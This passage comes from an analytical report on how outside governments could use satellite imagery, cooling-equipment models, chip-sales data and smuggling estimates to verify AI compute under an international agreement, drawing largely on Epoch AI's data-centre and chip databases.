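The two figures differ by less than one percent, which is remarkably close for a method that starts with counting fans. However, this agreement confirms only how much heat the towers can remove. The evidence for how much computing goes on in the building is much less clear.

Under Epoch AI's definitions, the cooling overhead at a Google site should be between 1 and 1.2. Dividing 210.5 MW by that range gives an IT power of 175 to 211 MW. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists each building at only 79 MW. Spare towers, or towers sized for extremely hot days, might explain some of the gap. If 79 MW is right, relying on the tower calculation alone would overstate the building's IT power by more than a factor of two.

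### How far off are the power estimates?

The true cooling capacity could in principle be double or half the model's estimate, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it, and a still image does not show how fast the fans turn. In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases it compared the model's results with less certain figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. Epoch AI concludes that 80 percent of the time, its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. If it estimates 100 MW, the actual power is therefore usually between 71 and 140 MW.

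These results probably overstate the model's accuracy a little. The largest error was initially bigger, and Epoch AI then adjusted the model using the same reference figures. There were also only two exact checks. A stronger test would use sites that were not used in the adjustment, preferably including some outside the United States, where equipment may look different.

Having several sources helps outsiders estimate how much power a data center needs. For Abilene, Epoch AI collected six estimates of the power each building needs, including overheads, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

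Later evidence fits that choice well. In September 2026 an executive of Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW. That is 103 MW of IT power per building, the same figure Crusoe had reported earlier, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. With the usual ratio of 1.4, it implies about 144 MW per building. But Oracle and Crusoe are partners in the project and may both have been quoting the same design document, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Without such disclosures from the partners, an analyst would have had a wider range of estimates.

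Outside estimates of a data center's power can span a very wide range. For Colossus in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI calculated a range of about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The federation rightly considers these broadly consistent, but a range that wide would also be consistent with many other figures.

The worst known error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin uses air-cooled condensers, which use fans to blow air over coils. Epoch AI mistook them for cooling towers, which evaporate water, and applied the wrong part of its cooling model. The resulting estimate was 1,500 megawatts (MW). The current estimate for the first building is 369 MW, about a quarter as much, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* does not list the cooling model among its evidence. Epoch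 AI noticed the mistake because 1,500 MW is unrealistic for a building of that size. If the wrong model had given 600 MW, that estimate might well have gone into the database.

Trackers still disagree about Fairwater, one of the most closely watched data centers in the world. SynMax, which sells satellite and drone monitoring of such projects, puts the first facility at 114 MW in *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), counting one hall of 72 MW and one of 42 MW. A foreign ministry that consulted both trackers would get estimates more than three times apart, though the two organizations may be measuring different things.

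The cooling method does not work at all on some buildings. The standard design of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, has no obvious fans on the outside, even though one such data center can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. That seems likely for companies that want cheap cooling, but a government that wants secrecy might pay extra for the design.

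### Is the building finished, and is it running?

Images are most useful when they show construction, because an analyst can compare pictures from different dates with what the developer said at the time. In October 2024 Khazna, a large data center builder in the Middle East, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna said that work had already begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground within it, which supports Khazna's claim.

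Khazna's next announcement matched the images less well. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found an image from April 3 in which crews had not finished laying the foundations. Crews could conceivably have put up a steel frame in the 18 days between that image and the announcement, but on May 28 and June 10 they still seemed to be putting concrete slabs over the base layer. The metal supports were nearing completion only around late August, when the eastern end of the building was still bare foundation.

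The federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the schedule had certainly slipped. In October 2024 Khazna promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and in its April update it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. The analysis used only images that anyone could view for free, so an analyst in any country could have done it. It showed that a developer had exaggerated its progress at a site it had itself announced, which is much easier than catching a developer that is hiding a site.

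Determining when a finished building starts operating is harder. At Abilene, Epoch AI relied partly on parked cars to judge this. On September 26, 2025, cars stood in neat rows beside the first building, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Four days later, Crusoe announced that the first phase, which covered both buildings, was "live". But Epoch AI counted only the first building as fully operational and dated the second to late December, based on a state filing and a later image.

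The next two buildings looked complete from above in March 2026, but had fewer cars beside them. On April 22 Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which suggested that these two buildings were not yet running, so Epoch AI estimated that they would start in late May. An analyst using only the photograph might have counted them two months early.

Forecasts are less certain than dates for completed work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that the first phase of Fairwater would start in March 2026, but Microsoft gave the actual date as April 16. It also forecast that Abilene would pass one gigawatt of total power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 MW each, and Epoch AI now estimates that the seventh and eighth began operating around November 1. Errors of one to four months would matter to investors, but probably not much to a government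 watching for a large buildup over several years.

Heat can be better evidence than cars. SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over Fairwater on August 20, 2026, two months after Microsoft announced that the first facility was fully operational. At one hall, the coils around the fans were warm in some sections and cooler in others, which suggests that the hall was running at partial load or still building up. Sunshine had warmed the roofs and concrete, but it would not explain differences between neighboring sections of the same equipment. The other hall gave no strong signal. SynMax attributes this to the hall's side-mounted cooling units rather than to idleness, but the camera alone could not have shown which explanation was right.

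A drone has to fly close to the site, which foreign analysts could hardly do in a country that wanted to keep them away. Thermal satellites avoid this problem. The newest commercial one, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026. Its pixels are up to 3.5 meters across, which should be enough to see the heat from buildings and large equipment. Its operator, SatVu, promotes this use in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* and tells investors that its images can reveal when a site starts running before the company behind the site announces it. These are marketing claims, and the results at Fairwater suggest that a site's cooling design will affect how well thermal imaging works.

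Epoch AI estimates that even working data centers typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their full power, because of idle time and maintenance. The IT power that an analyst infers from cooling equipment is therefore closer to a site's maximum than to its actual use.

### From megawatts to chips

An agreement on AI would probably set its limits in terms of computing capacity, so an outside government would want to convert megawatts into chips. Epoch AI uses this formula:

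Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for one AI chip. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. The product of the two overheads is 1.74 for one of Nvidia's recent systems.

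Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and contains only Nvidia H100s, which are rated at 700 watts each. With the overheads, each chip accounts for 700 × 1.74 = 1,218 watts. Dividing 100 million watts by 1,218 gives about 82,000 chips. This figure is illustrative. Epoch AI works out the server overhead for each Nvidia model from that model's data sheet, so it would get a somewhat different number for H100s.

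If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the true number of chips could be anywhere from 59,000 to 115,000. Even the low figure is thousands of times over the limit that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets for chips outside monitored facilities. At half their rated speed, the site's chips could reach the draft's ceiling for a training run in roughly five to ten hours. But the error would matter if an agreement gave each country a quota of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents, because outsiders could not tell whether a country with only this site was within its quota.

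All of this assumes that the analyst knows which chips are inside. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the type of chips in a data center, their number, or how much power they use. They considered this a serious weakness of satellite monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists, which recounts their argument, more or less concedes the point about chips but replies that images can still confirm that construction is going ahead and support broad estimates of capacity.

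Epoch AI can estimate a data center's power reasonably well, but it needs other evidence to identify the chips. If the company has not disclosed what it installed, Epoch AI uses estimates of which companies own which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. Under this method, a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 would contain Nvidia's B200, and a Google site that opened in early 2026 would contain a mixture of two generations of the TPU, Google's own AI chip.

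The choice makes a big difference. Epoch AI gives every building at Google's Omaha site the same IT power, 79 MW, but generally assumes newer chips in the later ones:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 |

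The third building has almost three times the computing capacity of the first, but nothing visible in an image accounts for the difference. A wrong guess about the chip generation could therefore easily cause a larger error than the cooling model does. Google could also replace the first building's chips with new ones, and if the power stayed the same, the view from above might not change at all.

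Permits reveal less about chips than about power, because they mainly concern generators, turbines and buildings. Images taken during construction sometimes help a little. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of equipment the owner plans, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That gives a rough idea of the number of racks, but not of what will go in them.

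A company's own chip count is much better evidence, and Epoch AI trusts power estimates based on chip counts more than those based on cooling. But readers can misunderstand the count. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 chips, so a reader told that a site has 50,000 GB200s might reasonably count 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean 50,000 B200s, and it checks other sources to be sure.

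The estimates of chip ownership also depend partly on the data center estimates. Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips, for example, come from its study of xAI's buildings. To avoid circular reasoning, it has to leave such figures out when it infers what a building contains. Outsiders who know the owner may still not know the user, because cloud companies rent computing capacity to AI developers under contracts that are often secret. Epoch AI labels its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site as speculative.

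If a government had bought its chips secretly, there would be no good data on chip ownership. An excluded state could then set only an upper limit on the data center's computing power, by assuming that the building was full of the most efficient chips the government could have obtained.

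## How many AI data centers would outsiders miss?

Outsiders who know where a data center is can usually estimate its power to within a factor of 1.4. Finding one that nobody has pointed out to them is harder. The best clue to how much they miss is Epoch AI's estimate that, on December 3, 2026, its database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

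### Where the 46 percent comes from

Epoch AI compares the sites it has located with a second database, which estimates how much computing capacity chipmakers have sold:

Coverage = computing capacity at listed sites ÷ deployed capacity implied by chip sales

This chip balance is crude: its numerator depends on guesses about which chips each building contains, and its denominator depends on an estimate of sales. The missing share could be anywhere from 21 to 70 percent, an interval wider than the estimate itself.

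Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts the IT power of the 99 sites it listed in late November at 15.7 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). If the missing chips used as much electricity per unit of computing as those at the listed sites, they would draw about 18 GW (range roughly 4 to 37). Eighteen gigawatts would supply nearly 15 sites the size of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest on the list. The true figure may be higher, since older chips use more power for the same work.

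Most of this missing capacity is probably unlisted rather than hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out any that opened before 2024. It also keeps an older database of more than 500 chip clusters and supercomputers, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so it presumably knows of many sites that are not among the 99. The speed at which the main list has grown points the same way:

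| Date | Sites listed | Estimated share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13, all in the United States | Not given |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| Early December 2026 | 99 (late November) | 46% |

The July figures come from *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Nobody built a sixth of the world's AI capacity between July and September, so most of that jump must have come from researchers adding sites that already existed or revising their estimates. The next 13 sites raised the share by only two points. World capacity was growing in the meantime, and the unlisted sites may also be smaller.

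However, the 46 percent figure cannot rule out secret sites. If a government bought chips through ordinary channels and installed them in secret, they would be part of the missing 54 percent, but Epoch AI could not distinguish them from chips in a small commercial data center. If the government had the chips made secretly, they would not be in the total at all, so Epoch AI could account for 100 percent of it and still miss them.

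The 46 percent figure isn't a detection rate either. To measure a detection rate, somebody would have to choose a region where an examiner already knew every data center, ask searchers who didn't know the locations to look for them, and count how many they found.

### American and Chinese sites

Most of the 99 sites are in the United States. Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, shows only three Chinese sites among the 86 on the September list. Globaia attributes the low count to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of where the world's computing is. Malaysia has two very large sites, of 473 and 422 MW, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a map of the same data.

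China certainly has more than a handful of AI data centers. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, which counted more than 250 built or announced in China by mid-2024. That count includes projects that may never open, and perhaps many small ones, so it doesn't mean that Epoch AI has missed some 250 very large data centers.

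Outsiders seem to have covered China thinly largely because of the language barrier and the effort required. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, has mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, with over 24 GW of capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) explains why outsiders had previously measured so little of this capacity. Most of the primary sources are in Chinese, the biggest tenant files no annual report with American regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never sold shares on a stock exchange. Published estimates of China's total capacity differed by a factor of 15. However, SemiAnalysis sells its building-level data, and buyers must still work out which data centers house AI chips.

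Researchers also withhold some information about China from the public record. In its separate database of clusters, Epoch AI removes the names and source links from Chinese entries and rounds their values to one significant figure, as its *AI supercomputers* explains. A foreign analyst can use those entries for rough totals but cannot check them or look up the sites.

Once analysts know where a Chinese site is, they can measure it much as they would an American one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia through seven sharp satellite images. In March 2026 one of its buildings had new cooling towers, but no water vapor above them and a crane still over the roof, so Epoch AI judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. By May 12 there were colored smears over some of the fans. These indicated that the fans were spinning, because a satellite records different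 colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Epoch AI now puts the campus at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Ownership can be harder to establish. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW site, also in Inner Mongolia, and names ByteDance as the owner and user of its chips, but marks both claims as speculative. Images can also be out of date. The latest one in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* dates from December 2025.

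Horinger, one of the largest data centers in China by computing capacity, has less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2 (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100-equivalents, 16 percent of the 1,475,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2. If these sites are typical, China's chips are spread over smaller sites than America's, and small sites are harder to find. A state outside a US-China agreement that relied on open sources would then be able to monitor the American side much better than the Chinese side.

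### How searchers find a site

Epoch AI usually learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then looks for them in images. For example, it first learned of Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, from The New York Times. Its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some buildings that might be data centers, and compared them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The silo hunters had similarly used Jilantai as a model for Yumen.

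Searchers also come across sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, Epoch AI found one Amazon site and one Microsoft site that it hadn't known about. But somebody had already published the name of the business park, as with the county in Mississippi. Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any news report, rumor or database.

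No public list of data centers is complete. The Federation of American Scientists names several partial ones, including Google's directory of its own sites and an atlas from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and notes that their accuracy varies. Epoch AI often finds an exact address in permits when images don't provide one. In countries that publish few permits, searchers lose this source of addresses and most of the evidence about what owners plan to build next.

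A data center may also look unlike the examples a searcher learned from. The federation based its visual guide mostly on big American sites. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors in any climate. Some of Amazon's buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

Even an obvious data center may have nothing to do with AI. Crews began clearing land for all three of Horinger's zones on the same day in October 2023. Two zones later got enough cooling for AI chips and the third did not, so Epoch AI could tell them apart. Checking the cooling works because AI chips give off so much heat in a small space. It would work less well on a building with only a few AI chips among thousands of ordinary servers.

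Wasil and colleagues suggest using machine learning to pick out likely sites from images, as researchers have done for nuclear facilities. But AI data centers are rare, so even an accurate program could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program scans a million large buildings, of which 100 are AI data centers. It correctly flags 95 percent of the data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings, producing 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Checking all of them with sharp images at $500 each would cost around $5 million, which many governments could afford but most NGOs could not. When targets are this rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the number of buildings that need checking.

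### Why small sites matter

Epoch AI warns that many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city blocks. A site in an existing building lacks the cleared land and new roof that often attract a searcher's attention.

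A campus with 1 GW of IT power would be the third-largest AI data center on Epoch AI's list, and reporters, investors and neighbors would all know about it. Twenty 50 MW sites would have the same total power and could hold about as many chips, roughly 820,000 H100s on the illustrative figures used earlier. But each would be an unremarkable industrial building with a fairly ordinary grid connection. Whether a developer could train one model across all of them depends on the network connections between them, but it could certainly use them to answer users' questions or train separate models.

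Splitting the campus into 20 small sites would probably not hide all of it. If searchers had a one-in-ten chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. On average they would find two, or 100 MW out of 1,000. They would therefore probably learn that hidden data centers existed but badly underestimate their total capacity. Finding one site might be enough under an agreement that required states to declare every site, but it would be much less useful under one that limited each country's total capacity. The chances also might not be independent, since whatever made one site hard to find could apply to all 20.

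Fifty megawatts is also far above the size that matters under the strictest proposals. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a training ceiling that 800 H100s could reach in about a month, and those chips would draw roughly 1 MW, including the usual overheads. A satellite search that found every site down to 50 MW could still miss clusters almost 50 times as large as a violator would need.

### What the verification papers recommend

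Verification researchers disagree about how much to expect from remote sensing. Wasil and colleagues, who are among the more hopeful, consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because computing equipment gives off heat that is difficult to mask. But the weaknesses they list include underground construction, sites disguised as other energy-intensive facilities, and computing spread over many small sites. They conclude that remote sensing and the other methods a state can use without permission are a "valuable starting point" that could plausibly detect large AI infrastructure. They would combine methods so that one covers the gaps in another.

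Commercial satellite images showed the underground halls at Natanz before crews buried them, but only after a tip had told analysts where to look. A buried data center would likewise be easiest to see during excavation, and it would still need electricity and a way to get rid of its heat.

Power data could help with sites that images miss, but outsiders can rarely get it. Wasil and colleagues describe two ways to monitor a suspect site's electricity use, obtaining data from the grid by espionage or installing measuring devices, and neither is open-source work. Published totals are easier to find, and economists have used China's energy consumption to question its official growth figures. In the United States, the grid operator MISO reported large new connections in 2024, many of them for data centers. Such figures could draw attention to a gigawatt of unexplained demand, but probably not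 to a megawatt.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend tracking chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They think covert sites may be hard to detect, and that progress in distributed training will allow many separate sites to work as one. Chips also pass through a narrow supply chain and are closer than buildings to the activity that an agreement would regulate. They would monitor buildings too, but expect chips to be the more reliable target.

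Their reasoning is persuasive for governments inside an agreement. But the tracking would depend on inspectors who count chips and install cameras, or on hardware that reports a chip's location. A state outside the agreement would have neither. It could try to follow chips through trade and company records, but that is a much weaker method.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from checking how known ones use their chips. Its six main layers of verification are security features on the chips, two kinds of monitoring device, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images and open-source information as "less robust" supplements, useful for telling inspectors where to go. Whistleblower programs and interviews depend on insiders, and the paper describes intelligence findings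 as "harder for third parties to verify". An excluded state is one of those third parties, so it might have to rely mostly on satellite images and open-source information.

### How much doubt can an agreement bear?

No method will prove that a country has no hidden data centers, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how they faced the same decision over nuclear testing. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections, which could settle doubtful cases but also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

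Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

Technical evidence mattered in that debate, but both sides used it selectively. A country could muffle an underground explosion, though experts were unsure how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed muffling would be easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters emphasized how hard it would be and what a country would risk if caught. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with some critics raising genuine defects and others citing every imaginable way to cheat in order to defeat an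 agreement they dislike.

Negotiators would have to settle how large an undeclared training run the monitoring must catch, how reliably, and how soon. Daley emphasizes speed, because a warning is of little use after a developer has trained the model and copied it. Outsiders have a good deal of time to detect large sites. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the start of land clearing and the opening of the first AI building, and at Bayin Ulanqab about 15. Open sources could give considerable reassurance to an excluded state that could tolerate some hidden computing as long as nobody secretly built a gigawatt campus, but almost no reassurance to one that wanted to know about every 1 MW cluster.

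The United States and China could reduce their doubts by inspecting each other's data centers, and might then agree to a limit that only inspectors can check. A state outside the agreement couldn't request even one inspection of the kind Khrushchev and Washington haggled over. It would have the best chance of checking compliance if the agreement also limited something large enough to see from above, such as the total power of a single site.

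## Can outsiders follow AI chips from factory to user?

Outsiders can follow AI chips fairly well until the designer sells them, and they know roughly how many the largest American technology companies own. They can trace little of what happens to chips that go to small cloud companies and resellers, where most of the known smuggling to China has happened.

An AI chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia and Google design chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Packaging then joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory made by other companies. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro builds the packaged chips into servers, and a distributor may resell them. The final owner installs the servers in a data center and often rents them to somebody else.

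### What each step leaves on the public record

At the factory, the evidence is mostly financial. TSMC reports its revenue, and analysts estimate what it charges for a wafer and how it divides its packaging lines among customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much advanced silicon, packaging and memory the leading chip designers use. The supply of these components limits how many chips each designer can sell.

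Packaging data helped outsiders closely estimate how many Trainium2 chips Amazon had. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging plans to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million of them that year. SemiAnalysis estimated 2025 production at about four times the 2024 level, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024 and just under 1.4 million over the two years. A year later Amazon disclosed that it had slightly more than 1.4 million, as Epoch AI recounts.

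The records get worse once the chips go to a server maker. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server maker rather than the company that will use the chips. Publicly traded server makers also publish their revenue, but not who received each machine.

Customs offices record servers that cross a border, but under very broad codes. Nvidia's servers fall under code 8471.50 and its separate accelerator cards under 8473.30. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, these codes alone don't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Official statistics also miss chips inside other products. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculates that the United States must import about 15 percent of the world's chip production. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) found that the country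 reports only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3 percent of the world total. Presumably much of the rest arrives inside computers and phones.

Customs data are still useful for estimating national shares. In *AI chips*, Epoch AI combined them with domestic production figures and concluded that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

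Some records cover only a few chips. Public universities and institutes in China publish some of their purchases, and American court papers describe shipments that prosecutors consider illegal. Investigators can also examine the hardware, though sellers have found ways to deceive them. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives describes smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and attached the copies to other machines.

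### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's Chip Sales database starts with money, because most designers publish their revenue but not the number of chips they sell. The basic calculation is a division:

Chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price of that model

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI uses executives' statements on earnings calls to divide this revenue among chip models, and estimates chip prices from news reports and analysts. It attributes about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025 to sales outside China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. At around $30,000 each, that would be 4.2 million chips, close to the 4.3 million given by Epoch AI's full model.

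Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of the newer Blackwells outside China, which offers a partial check on Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI took this statement into account when it chose its Hopper prices, so the Blackwell figure is the better test. Its model had 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 percent too few. It also had too many Hoppers, so its total number of chips was nearly right. Its total computing capacity was about 7 percent too low, because a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100. This is a good result, but Nvidia discloses more than its competitors do.

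The method needs more guesswork for Google's TPUs because Google doesn't publish how many it buys. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from the revenue of Broadcom, which handles the chips' production. It estimates the price per chip by adding up the cost of silicon, memory and packaging, then allowing for Broadcom's profit margin. This gives about $12,000 for the seventh-generation TPU. One research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would buy 50 percent more chips.

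Epoch AI's largest known error was in estimating Amazon's chips. It first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the size of two Amazon data centers and guesses about their share of the total. That was about 1.8 times the number Amazon disclosed, which Epoch AI now mainly uses.

Epoch AI estimates that designers sold over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing the cumulative total to about 20 million. That total is certainly much higher now. The capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent confidence intervals that mostly extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. The database omits some smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10 percent of the world's capacity, and still counts chips that owners have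 retired.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

A second database, Chip Owners, divides these sales among buyers. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud and internet customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among individual companies, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from about 11 to 13 percent because the lower figure would have meant Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom.

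Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. That concentration makes chips easier for outsiders to track, since all five companies publish accounts. But Epoch's database doesn't cover where the chips are, so a government could learn that Microsoft had bought a million chips without learning which country they were in.

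The estimates are best for a company that publishes its own counts. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips, told investors that in 2024 it grew from 53,000 chips and 70 MW to 250,000 chips and 360 MW. That is 1,472 watts per added chip, close to the 1,454 watts given by Epoch AI's method for estimating the power of H100 servers. The match is good evidence that analysts can convert megawatts into chips when they know the chip model. At CoreWeave's rate, a 100 MW site would hold about 68,000 H100s, compared with the 82,000 implied by the general ratio of 1.74.

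Outsiders find it harder to track who uses AI chips than who owns them, because most AI developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind was using 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. The estimate for OpenAI is 1.7 million, with a narrower range of 1.3 to 2.2 million, largely because OpenAI disclosed how much power its computing uses.

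Roughly a quarter of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't list separately, including dozens of small cloud companies and projects backed by foreign governments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says there is no comprehensive breakdown of this group. Most smuggled chips seem to have passed through server makers or small Asian cloud companies, so monitors have the fewest records on the companies they would most want to track.

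### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. China doesn't prohibit the resale of chips that were illegally exported from other countries, so sellers there can advertise fairly openly.

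The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, used those advertisements in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers described their stock, listings for complete servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards averaged 400. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The report also relied on six news organizations that had reported large-scale smuggling, partly from talking to smugglers.

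CNAS then multiplied its estimates of the number of sellers and the number of chips per seller. Its central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval of about 20,000 to 800,000. The interval is so wide because both inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI, which later adopted much of this method, allows for 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends of those ranges gives under 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

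Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. The resale method counts sellers, as CNAS did, and gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The diversion method adds up chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate channels, discounts doubtful allegations, and scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. Its median is 530,000. Averaging the two sets of simulations, with more weight on diversion, gives an estimate of about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

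Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have noticed between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent, an assumption based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true total would be a quarter larger than the known cases if the rate were 80 percent, and ten times as large if it were 10 percent.

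| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates in this table are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected forward from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's model of the resale market. Kristensen and colleagues worry about the same "echo chamber" in warhead counts. In *How Much Compute Does China Have*, ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of its own. A state without a large intelligence service would have only the public estimates.

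### Who supplied the evidence?

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the known diversions on Epoch AI's list, and outsiders did not solve either case on their own. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment states that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025, while Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion did. Prosecutors supplied the decisive evidence, and they can obtain business records and private messages that researchers cannot buy. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes some of the smugglers' methods that such messages have revealed.

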